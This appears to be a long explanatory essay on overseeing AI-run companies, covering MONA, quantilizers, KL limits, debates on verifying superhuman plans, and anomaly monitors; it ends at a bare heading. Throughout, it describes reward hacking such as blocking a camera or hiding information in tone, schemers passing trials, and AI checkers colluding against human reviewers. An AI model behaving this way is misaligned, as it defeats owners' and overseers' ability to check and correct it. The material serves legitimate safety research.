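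The third task used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The system earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, but the designers wanted only one box there, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The system could score with both boxes by first pushing one in front of the camera. Systems that planned only one step ahead with good approval behaved as intended, while systems with a longer horizon learned to block the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the researchers' released data for a neural-network version. Ordinary training ended with a cheating rate of 91.5%, compared with 0% for MONA. MONA did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time.

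These results are clear, but they come from toy problems. In each task, a person could easily understand the honest solution, and also the cheat once they examined it. No task contained a brilliant strategy that humans could not follow. The experiments therefore show what MONA can prevent, but not how much performance is lost when the best strategy is beyond human understanding.

### What the overseer may look at

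In a further test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model read each rewritten application and make the loan decision, and they used the result of that decision as the approval. The training was still myopic, but the model went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because that led the fixed copy to make decisions that scored well.

Approval can depend on outcomes to varying degrees. The researchers describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the freight company.

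| What the owners base approval on | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help them finish the plan themselves | Rules out plans they could judge but not carry out |
| Their forecast of how useful the step is if the AI systems carry on | Owners can misjudge a single step |
| A forecast by somebody better, such as a prediction market | Forecasters may foresee a high score and not mention the trick behind it |
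| The result when the owners carry on from the step in a simulator | The AI systems may nudge them into completing a trick unawares |
| The result when the AI systems carry on in a simulator | Stops only tricks that the simulator cannot represent |
| The real result | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to often be right, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. The third is a problem for owners who plan to hire experts. If the experts predict only that selling the depots will raise reported profit, their advice may lead the owners to approve an accounting trick.

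In the camera task, approval came from a calculation with the intended behavior built in. No real overseer has such a calculation, so Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with two simple statistical models trained on examples to recognize intended behavior and cheating. In the best run with calibrated models, the system never cheated, but it did the intended job only 11.9% of the time. This suggests that good approval is hard to produce even on a sixteen-square grid. It is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because a system that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. The result may reflect too little training, since Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals. Most were also not repeated.

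### What the method does not stop

MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written a program that recognized each test and returned a stored answer, which requires no planning. The researchers argue that one-step cheating is usually easier to catch, provided that designers make the steps small enough to judge accurately. This condition is demanding for a company, because a decision as large as selling the depots could be a single contract. The owners would have to break the decision into parts they understood before MONA could protect them.

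MONA only removes the reward for planning multi-step tricks, so it also does not guarantee good conduct over several steps. A system might still carry out the first half of a trick without planning the rest, because that half looks good on its own, or it might keep bad habits from earlier training.

The researchers also acknowledge that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", because it showed foresight that surprised people. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably find and fix reward hacking in those systems before it did great harm. They tied this advice to how capable the systems were, writing that once models look able to copy themselves and spread, developers should presume that some important reward hacking will go undetected.

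MONA does not limit a system to human performance, however. Suppose an expert can estimate, for any action, how well things would go if the expert took over afterward. A system that always picks the action with the highest estimate will do at least as well as the expert, since it could have picked the expert's own choice. It will do better wherever the expert would have overlooked a better option but can recognize it when shown. Freight owners, for example, might never think of a particular route network but still see why it saves fuel when it is presented to them.

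### Quantilizers

MONA needs an overseer to judge every kind of step during training. An older proposal avoids this by limiting how far the system can depart from what people would do. Jessica Taylor devised it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. Taylor called the design a quantilizer, and it works as follows:

1. Start from a trusted baseline, such as the actions a competent human manager might take, each with its probability.
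2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the stated goal.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the baseline's probability, for instance the best 1%.
4. Choose at random from what is left, in proportion to the baseline's probabilities.

If q is 1, the system imitates the manager. As q shrinks toward zero, the system comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the manager might conceivably have taken.

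Step 4 divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, a bound that Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, writes as

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

where D(a) is the baseline's probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's. With q at 0.01, a one-in-ten-thousand action has a probability of at most 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1%.

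The same bound limits harm. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so if no probability grows more than a hundredfold, neither does expected harm. If a human manager's decisions cause an average of $5,000 in damage that never appears in the accounts, a quantilizer that replaces the manager would cause at most $500,000 on average. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or understands why the system chose a particular action. Taylor also showed that no other method does better on the stated goal while keeping this guarantee.

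The guarantee also weakens as the moves become more unusual. To be certain of making a move that the baseline makes one time in 10,000, a quantilizer needs a q of 0.0001, and the guarantee then allows 10,000 times the baseline's harm. A quantilizer will not choose a strictly novel plan, one that no manager would ever propose, at any q, because the plan's baseline probability is zero.

A hundredfold increase in harm is not very reassuring when the baseline has a small chance of disaster, and the increase compounds across decisions. If the freight company quantilizes three decisions separately, each with a q of 0.1, a harmful sequence of three can become 1,000 times as likely (10 × 10 × 10). Running a company involves a long series of decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

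Carey also found that the guarantee is useful only when the stated goal can overrate actions but has limited room to underrate them. Without that limit, the hidden benefits of some ordinary actions can cancel out the hidden harms of others, so the baseline looks harmless on average even though the actions the quantilizer keeps are terrible.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. A system trained to maximize the score exploited the faults in all three, for example by trapping the pinball between two bumpers where it scored forever. Quantilizers beat that system on the true measure in every task. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two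 tasks. Owners would be unlikely to pay for a superhuman planner if its results were often no better than imitating people.

It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer for serious use. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests taking a generative model that has learned to produce humanlike actions and sampling from it under conditions that favor high-scoring ones. But in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, an advocate of a related proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem.

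### How a system can stay close to the baseline and still go wrong

Developers of language models already use a looser constraint. During reinforcement learning, they penalize the model for moving too far from a base model that has learned to imitate human writing. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose an observer watches the actions and tries to tell whether the trained system or the base model produced them. The KL divergence is the average evidence the observer gets when the trained system is acting, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Always making a move that the base model would make one time in ten thousand adds 9.2 nats, so a limit of 10 nats leaves room for only one move like move 37, made with certainty.

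Distance is a rough proxy for danger because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it has no direct connection to how harmful an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a deeper fault, which is that limiting distance keeps the system close to an imitation of trusted people, not to the people themselves.

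Suppose that trusted managers would never bribe an official. Their records can't prove this, so an imitator trained on those records assigns bribery a probability of one in a thousand. A system that bribes officials one time in a thousand is at zero distance from the imitator but at infinite distance from the managers, who never do it.

The gap is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave, favoring simpler ones. One hypothesis describes the managers as they are. Another describes them the same way until some unprecedented event, after which they maximize the score by any means. The second requires only a slightly longer program, so it starts with only somewhat less weight, and no past record can count against it because the event has never occurred. When the event occurs, the imitator still gives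 some probability to ruthless score-maximizing, so a system constrained to stay close to the imitator can act that way while departing from it only a little.

More training data hardly helps. It makes unprecedented events harder to describe, but the researchers prove that ones with simple descriptions keep occurring for an extremely long time. They compare this with self-driving cars, which constantly meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An AI-run organization with a truly new strategy would create unprecedented conditions for itself.

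Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student in a conversation, and they trained a second copy by reinforcement learning to play the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, with an empty reply scored as a neutral 0.5. They capped the teacher's distance from the original Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

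With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student said nothing back, and the teacher received half a point for each empty exchange. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats, but further silence was then the obvious continuation and used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less reliably. A 10-nat limit sounds strict, since it corresponds to conduct that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. But the researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps meeting a student's remarks with silence. When GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher over the 20-nat one 88.7% of the time.

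The result was a silly teacher rather than a dangerous one, and it doesn't confirm the whole theory. But it does show a problem that a limit on total distance would miss in a company. The AI systems could use up the whole limit on one strange decision, such as selling the depots, and everything they did afterward would look routine for a company without depots.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one model gives zero probability to the managers bribing an official, the imitator does too. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system stops and asks a human for help. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".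 In theory, the requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator for a realistic system.

Developers can also build pessimism into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a language-model experiment with a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic. Removing the distance penalty led to reward hacking with an ordinary reward model, but the model trained with the pessimistic one did better without the penalty. This approach would let a system move far from human habits where there is good evidence for a high score, which suits owners better than a ban on anything unusual. It still depends on the reward model giving low enough scores where the evidence is weak, and owners can't easily check that for a strategy they don't understand.

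### Will bolder competitors win?

The obvious objection is that a freight company using only plans its owners can follow would probably lose customers to a rival using any plan that scores well. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues say their own method has "no roadmap to A+ performance", only to results that are decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

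One reply is that the rival's lead may be false. In the programming experiment, the unrestricted model scored higher on the measure used but wrote worse programs. Similarly, a rival that books sales twice will look better than an honest company for a while. This reply does not apply if the rival's profits are real. Even if they are false, the reply is weaker in business than in a laboratory, because high reported profits attract investors, and the rival can use their money to cut prices and drive out a more careful competitor before anyone discovers the problem.

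Another reply is that the restricted company would lose less than people expect, because there are many good plans that humans miss but could follow. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) argues similarly about a pessimistic agent that learns from a human mentor. The agent provably comes to perform at least about as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less. To guess how far a 99% pessimistic agent would surpass the mentor, Cohen and Hutter ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real on the evidence they have, and tentatively answer "very often". That is plausible for a freight company, where much of the available gain probably lies in better routes and prices that humans could follow. But the argument is informal, and the advantage of opaque plans could grow as AI systems improve.

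Whether owners should use strategies nobody can follow also depends on how much a bad one could lose. Suppose such a strategy gains $10 million if it is good and loses $40 million if it is bad, and the owners cannot tell which it is. Using these strategies makes money on average only if more than 80% of them are good, since 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. If the possible loss is also $10 million, the threshold falls to 50%. Owners who could lose the whole company should demand far better odds than owners who could lose one season's profit.

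But averages do not fully answer the objection. Suppose 20 rivals each stake their company on a baffling plan with a one-in-five chance of success. The bet is a poor one for most owners, and about 16 of the rivals will fail. But there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, and the careful company must then compete with it. So a bolder competitor may well win even when boldness is a mistake for nearly everyone who tries it. A careful company can't fix that alone, but a regulator could by holding every company to the same rule. The regulator would need a way to tell whether the people who signed a plan had understood it.

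Owners need not apply the restriction to everything. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that MONA may be worth using early in special cases where developers cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and do not trust their monitors to catch them all. The freight company could let its AI systems route trucks by methods nobody understands, since a bad route wastes only a few hours and some fuel. Selling the depots is harder to undo, so the owners have better reason to insist on a plan they can follow, even if a rival doesn't insist on one.

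## The dispute over whether principals can check what they cannot follow

Owners have the most reason to demand a plan they can follow when they have no other way to check it. But people often rely on work they can't follow, as patients do with surgeons and juries do with engineers who testify. Some researchers expect that owners could check a superhuman strategy in much the same way. Others think these examples are misleading because surgeons and engineers are not much smarter than the people who rely on them, and checking fails when the gap in intelligence is large.

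### Is checking easier than inventing?

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute or two. Engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but a user can quickly see whether the site works.

Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. This belief isn't evidence that business plans are easy to check, because it only concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check.

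Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, defends the hopeful view from experience instead. He thinks that in virtually every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one. He thinks this applies to deceit too, since investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. They miss many frauds, but he thinks a meaningful chance of catching each one is enough to make delegation work.

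John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offered a counterexample from computing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. Christiano replied that he doesn't have to accept every possible program. If he asked for one that stops and couldn't tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back. The freight company's owners could likewise return the plan to sell the depots and ask for one they can check. The AI systems would then have to make their plans checkable, but the owners would lose any good plan that can't be made checkable.

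The hopeful view also depends on help from other AI systems. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in it, but if a second model pointed out a possible bug, confirming it would be far easier than finding it. In the freight company, the owners might never discover the mislabelled column behind the cold-storage forecast, but they could check the database once a second system pointed to it. The method is better at exposing bad plans than at clearing good ones, because when the second system reports no flaw, the plan may be sound or the flaw may be too well hidden.

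### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Suppose the company's AI systems recommend selling the depots and a rival AI system advises against it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust without becoming an expert. He discusses five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" who rate them, signs of interest or bias, and track records. These are mostly evidence about the expert, so a layperson can use them without understanding the strategy.

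The owners could start with the arguments. Much of what each system tells them will be esoteric, Goldman's word for statements that only an expert can judge, but they can still watch how the exchange goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts less weight on quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. Language models are nearly always quick and smooth, so this sign is worthless with them. Rebuttals are also weaker evidence from a system than from a person, because a system much better at arguing than its audience might win while being wrong.

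The owners might next ask how many other systems agree. Goldman shows with a little probability theory why the number alone can mislead. Suppose adviser X endorses the plan. The strength of this evidence is a likelihood ratio: the chance that X would endorse the plan if it were good, divided by the chance that X would endorse it if it were bad. When adviser Y endorses it as well, the combined ratio is

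[P(X | good) / P(X | bad)] × [P(Y | X, good) / P(Y | X, bad)]

where X and Y stand for each adviser's endorsement. If X endorses 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, the first fraction is 4, and owners who began at even odds should become 80% confident. A fully independent Y with the same accuracy contributes another factor of 4 and raises their confidence to 94%. But if Y is an exact copy of X that always reaches the same verdict, the second fraction is 1. The owners stay at 80%, however many copies they ask. A close relative of X might endorse 95% of the good plans that X endorses and 90% of the bad ones. Its support would raise their confidence only to about 81%.

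Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He points out that even a follower who sometimes disagrees may add no evidence, if the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Asking several copies of a language model can catch a random error, because their answers vary, but it won't catch a mistaken belief or a goal they all acquired in training. Systems from different developers should be more independent, though they learn from much of the same text. A second expert can also add evidence by testing the first one's reasons instead of repeating them, which is the hope behind debate and other technical methods of checking.

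Appraisals by meta-experts include degrees, licences and professional ratings. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because certifiers pass people who have mastered what the certifiers consider fundamental. The nearest equivalents for AI systems are test scores and outside evaluations. Human examiners can grade a system on problems with known answers, but they cannot certify that it has mastered a strategy no human understands. If AI systems do the grading, the owners again need to know how closely the graders are related to the system being graded.

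Signs of interest are easier for a layperson to use. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. A reader can suspect bias from those figures without knowing anything about cancer. An AI system, however, has no salary or shares to look up. The owners can ask what its developer stands to gain, and they can check whether the plan benefits anyone unexpected. But a goal that the system picked up in training leaves no documents to check. If related systems share that goal, the owners face a bias that runs through a whole field, which Goldman considers an especially hard case for outsiders.

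Track records may be the best evidence of the five. Goldman points out that laypeople can use them because a claim only experts can assess now may later become one anyone can check. Only an astronomer can work out in advance whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city can see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands the method. Track records carry over to AI better than the other four sources, because the record of one copy is also evidence about every other copy. But they have statistical limits, and good past results mostly bear on the wisdom question, since a disloyal system could have an excellent record until it reached a decision that mattered to its goals.

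Goldman describes his conclusion about human experts as "decidedly mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom." The outlook is worse for AI, and worst for judging whether an AI is loyal, because evidence of its interests would help most but is also the hardest to find.

### How judges review decisions they could not have made

Company law has long had to deal with loyalty and wisdom separately. Many large US companies register in Delaware, where shareholders often ask judges to review business decisions that the judges are poorly placed to evaluate. Under the business judgment rule, the judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. The H2O casebook note *Aronson v. Lewis* explains that shareholders must present evidence against this presumption. If they can't, courts let even a bad decision stand.

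Courts are much stricter when the decision-makers had a conflict of interest. Directors who stand on both sides of a deal may have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal had used UOP's own information to calculate that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal. Nobody told UOP's independent directors. The Delaware Supreme Court found the process unfair without having to decide whether the merger was a clever idea. Thompson (2025), in *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court*, counts the case among six from 1983 to 1986 that together brought remarkable changes to the law.

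*Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) shows how much evidence of a conflict a shareholder needs to sue on a company's behalf without first asking the board to act. Meyers Parking System had given a generous employment contract and interest-free loans to Leo Fink, a 75-year-old director who owned 47% of its shares. A shareholder sued without asking the board, arguing that Fink controlled it. A lower court let the case proceed, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It held that Fink's 47% stake was not enough on its own, and that the shareholder needed specific facts raising a reasonable doubt about the directors' independence or about whether they had exercised valid business judgment.

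The rule also protects only directors who inform themselves. In the Delaware Supreme Court case *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share when the market price was about $38. They decided in a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, without a study of the company's value. The court found them grossly negligent, although the price may well have been good and nobody had shown that they were disloyal. Mitchell (2023), in *Proceduralism*, calls this the first of three decisions in eighteen months that weakened the rule and shocked the business world. Delaware's legislature soon allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

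The Disney litigation tested whether a very expensive failure could count as disloyalty. Disney hired Michael Ovitz, a friend of its chief executive, as president in 1995 and dismissed him about 14 months later with a payment worth around $130 million. After a long trial, a Delaware judge criticized how the directors handled the matter but ruled in 2005 that they had not breached their duties. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2006 that falling short of best practice was not bad faith, though deliberately ignoring a duty would be.

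These cases show that people can check whether decision-makers are loyal while largely not judging whether their decisions are wise. A judge who knows nothing about parking can still find out who received the loans and what the other directors knew. The freight company's owners could do the same by leaving ordinary decisions to the AI systems and strictly examining any decision that might benefit the systems or their developer.

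The method depends on several things that an AI-run company may lack. One is an identifiable interest, such as Fink's in the contract that named him. Because judges know what people commonly want, finding no money or family tie is fair evidence that a director is loyal. Finding no conflict is much weaker evidence when nobody knows an AI system's goals. The method also depends on disclosure. Courts can make directors hand over documents and testify under oath, but an AI system's account of its reasons may not describe what produced the decision. Directors also know that they could lose money and reputation if they are disloyal. An AI system has no money to lose, and a fine on the company would fall on the owners, whom the disloyalty had already harmed.

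*Van Gorkom* raises a further difficulty because it requires somebody to be informed. The AI systems may have read everything about cold storage, while the human directors who approve the plan understand hardly any of it. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care, but choosing an AI expert that way requires the kinds of evidence that Goldman describes.

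### Why a smarter planner may be uncheckable

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (first published in June 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky rejects the hopeful view that people can check plans they cannot follow. He argues that a plan from a system smarter than people in some domain takes effect through a world they only partly understand, so they cannot tell from inspecting the plan whether its results will be good. If they can foresee everything the plan will do, in his view, the system must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

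He uses "pivotal act" to mean an act powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI, and he concludes that humans could not check any such act and then safely carry it out. Selling some depots matters far less, but the same reasoning would apply to any plan whose value comes from facts that the owners don't know.

Yudkowsky also doubts that watching a system's conduct or asking other systems would help. A system that understands its situation can deceive people by choosing what to show them, including about how capable it is. A system used as a checker may also have its own goals. In one of his examples, a system that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs of a system that secretly wants staples. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, and a sufficiently intelligent checker can verify the commitment. This is speculative, since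 it requires systems that can reason reliably about each other's code. But simpler cooperation between systems would be enough to undermine Leike's method for finding bugs.

Christiano thinks the claim that people couldn't check such proposals is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. One weakness of the claim is that Yudkowsky sets a high standard for checking. The passenger in his airport example doesn't foresee every turn but still has good reason to expect to arrive, provided the driver is loyal and competent. People can also check some powerful results without matching the author's ability. For example, a simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however brilliant the mathematician. A doubter can answer that a proof is either valid or not, while a business plan's success depends on how customers, rivals and courts react.

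Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that delegation often goes badly because the person delegating doesn't know what to pay attention to. For example, he expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that he would gladly have paid to remove. Manufacturers have no reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't know to look for them.

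A buyer may not be able to state the test a product should pass. Wentworth says he couldn't specify which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. The freight company's owners, who have never settled what they want from the business, are in the same position. Results may not help either. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. If it fails, a worker may never learn whether his own part was the cause.

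One reader replied that when he researches popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't noticed. Others objected that Wentworth had changed the claim. The hopeful view is that checking a refrigerator is easier than building one, which can be true even if buyers miss many flaws. Wentworth answered that he didn't need most properties to be hard to check, because people cannot safely delegate to an AI system if their survival depends on even one property they can't verify. This is the doubters' strongest point, and it applies to the freight company, whose owners could verify the forecasts, contracts and accounts and still be ruined if they couldn't verify loyalty.

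Doubters also use a counting argument. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible reports would convince the owners, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them recommend good plans. A convincing report picked at random would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of recommending a good plan, which is practically zero. But nobody writes reports at random. An honest adviser looks for a good plan first and then explains it. If the argument worked as stated, it would also be a reason to distrust human experts. The danger it describes can still arise in training. If developers reward a system for convincing people, and nothing else pushes it toward being right, they have no reason to expect its convincing reports to recommend good plans.

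### A child hires a chief executive

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, compared people who train powerful AI systems to an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire a chief executive, who will also invest the child's wealth and make the decisions a parent would. The child has no résumés or references to consult and must design interviews or work trials to choose someone.

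Some applicants are saints, who want what is best for the child. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now or follows the instructions literally. Others are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

The child could ask the applicants to explain their strategies and choose the one that makes most sense. But what makes sense to an eight-year-old may be a terrible strategy, and a schemer can say whatever will win the job. The child could instead choose the adult whose decisions are most like the child's own, but an adult who really decided like an eight-year-old would ruin the company, and a schemer could pretend to until hired. The child could also let each applicant run things for a while and hire whoever produced the most money or happiness. That would favor sycophants who sacrifice the future for quick results, as well as schemers who behave well during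 the trial. The money may be gone before the child is old enough to see the mistake.

Cotra presents this as an imperfect analogy, and it does make checking harder than it has to be. She rules out résumés and references, which are most of what other people could tell the child about the applicants. Real owners can hire accountants and outside evaluators and consult competing AI systems. The gap between an eight-year-old and an adult is also much larger than any gap yet visible between owners and AI managers. The work trial fails with or without references, though. It can show that an applicant is able to run the company, but a schemer and a saint may run it identically until the trial ends.

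### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards of success, but much of it concerns facts that researchers could investigate.

Optimists and doubters disagree about whether it is easier to fool a careful checker than to do good work. Optimists concede that fooling people is easier when the review is short, but they expect good work to become the easier option once reviewers have plenty of time and well-informed critics. Doubters expect a sufficiently capable system to stay ahead of the reviewers.

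The two sides also disagree about whether non-experts can recognize a flaw once somebody points it out. Christiano has looked at entries from a contest for programs that hide malicious behavior, and thinks laypeople can recognize the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. He has asked for examples where they can't. Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, and adds that juries are notoriously unreliable at judging lawyers' arguments. Experiments can reveal these failures by using questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't.

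People also disagree about whether honesty carries over from work they can check to work they can't. Cotra reports that optimists think a model that developers reward for honest answers to checkable questions will probably answer other questions honestly too. Pessimists think training is more likely to produce a schemer, which would give the same answers to the checkable questions as an honest model. They also expect schemers to cooperate rather than report each other's faults, while optimists think developers can reward models for exposing bad conduct.

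Finally, it matters whether the first serious failures will be small enough to survive. Christiano's standard, a meaningful chance of catching each fraud, suits owners who can absorb a loss, remove the culprit and improve their checks. The optimists Cotra describes expect many chances to practise on milder versions of the problem, while the pessimists often expect only a couple of years between the first true schemers and systems powerful enough to determine humanity's long-term future.

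## Whether anomaly detectors penalize competence

Owners of an AI-run company must notice its first serious failure while it is still small if they hope to survive it. Anomaly detection appeals to them because it measures only how far the company's behavior is from a baseline, so nobody has to understand the company's plans. But an excellent plan may also be far from the baseline, so the value of a flag depends on how often loyal companies trigger one.

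### How a monitor measures unusual conduct

Monitors of this kind already exist for single AI agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents one for language-model agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The monitor looks for silent failures, in which the agent stops before finishing the task, reports no error and ends with a polite message.

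The monitor reads the agent's activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. For the main agent, Llama-3.1-8B, it records 4,096 of them at each step, just before the agent acts. It then works as follows:

1. From past runs that succeeded, calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ (the typical distance from the mean) of each number.
2. Score each step of a new run by its distance from those means.
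3. Give the run the score of its most unusual step.
4. Flag the run if its score is higher than the scores of 90% of the successful runs.

The distance in step 2 is

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

where hₜ is the list of activations at step t and d is the length of the list. The double bars mean squaring the entries, adding them up and taking the square root. If every activation is one standard deviation from its mean, the step scores 1. If every activation is three standard deviations away, it scores 3.

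The calculation uses only successful runs, so it would suit owners who have no examples of drift to learn from. But step 4 makes the monitor flag about a tenth of successful runs by design, and these are the runs that least resemble the other successes.

Naagarajan and Streif tested the monitor on 660 runs, 64 of which had succeeded. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.787, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run had a 78.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Counting the steps in each run gave 0.716, and measuring how unusual the agent's text was gave 0.551. A language model that read the whole transcript and judged whether the agent had failed reached 0.433, no better than guessing, and called 99% of the runs failures.

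So unusual behavior was a sign of failure in these agents, but the failures were mostly failures of competence. Of 596 failed runs checked, only 66 contained an action that put the customer's goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent gave up while the goal was still attainable. In one failed run, an agent invented an order number and quit when the system rejected it. A company that has drifted but still plans well would neither invent the number nor quit. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only the failures without any software tool errors, the AUROC fell to 0.624. They did not test runs that succeeded by a method no human would have thought of, so their results don't show how often the monitor would flag such runs.

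### Most flags are false when failures are rare

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all monitored runs or organizations that have in fact gone wrong. If b is the base rate, c the share of bad cases that the monitor catches and f the share of good cases that it flags, then

precision = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Naagarajan and Streif measured c and f for a version of their monitor that also used tool errors and the agent's text. In the set of runs they used, 87% failed, a rate no business would tolerate. They then used c and f to calculate the monitor's precision at lower failure rates.

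| Good runs flagged | Failures caught | Precision if 87% of runs fail | Precision if 5% fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.6% | 98.8% | 38% | 10% |
| 10% | 63.2% | 97.8% | 25% | 6% |

The monitor is equally good in all three precision columns. Precision falls because good runs become so numerous that even a small share of them outnumbers the failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs a person should review first, not to replace the person.

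### A second threshold for novel reasoning

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes different responses to small and large distances from a baseline. Its framework, meant for financial institutions, monitors the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts. Software converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The baseline is the average list for a set of approved samples, at least 500 of them for the riskiest agents. The drift measure D is one minus the cosine of the angle between the baseline and the average list for the agent's latest 100 pieces of reasoning, so it is 0 when the two point the same way.

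When D passes a threshold δ, a person reviews some of the agent's reasoning while the agent keeps working. When D passes 1.5δ, or a review takes too long, the software takes the agent out of service along with every agent that depends on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj want the gap between the two thresholds to spare "a legitimately novel but correct line of reasoning".

The gap should help an agent that is slightly unusual. But both thresholds apply to the same distance, so the monitor will treat a correct strategy that is unusual enough exactly like a fault. Their simulation did not test this case, because it included no agent that was both novel and sound. The monitor perfectly separated ten sound agents whose reasoning resembled the baseline from seven whose reasoning the researchers had shifted far from it.

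The simulation did show that a simple statistical error can penalize good agents. A common way to set the threshold δ is to split the 500 approved samples in half and see how far apart the two averages usually fall. In use, however, the monitor compares an average of 500 samples with an average of 100, and averages of small samples vary more. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves, but to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in use, which is 50% more. A threshold that should have flagged 5% of the sound agents in the riskiest class flagged about 90% of them. Owners who missed the error would have suspected nearly all their most important agents at once. Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed it by also using samples of 500 and 100 to set the threshold.

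### When better strategies make flags less reliable

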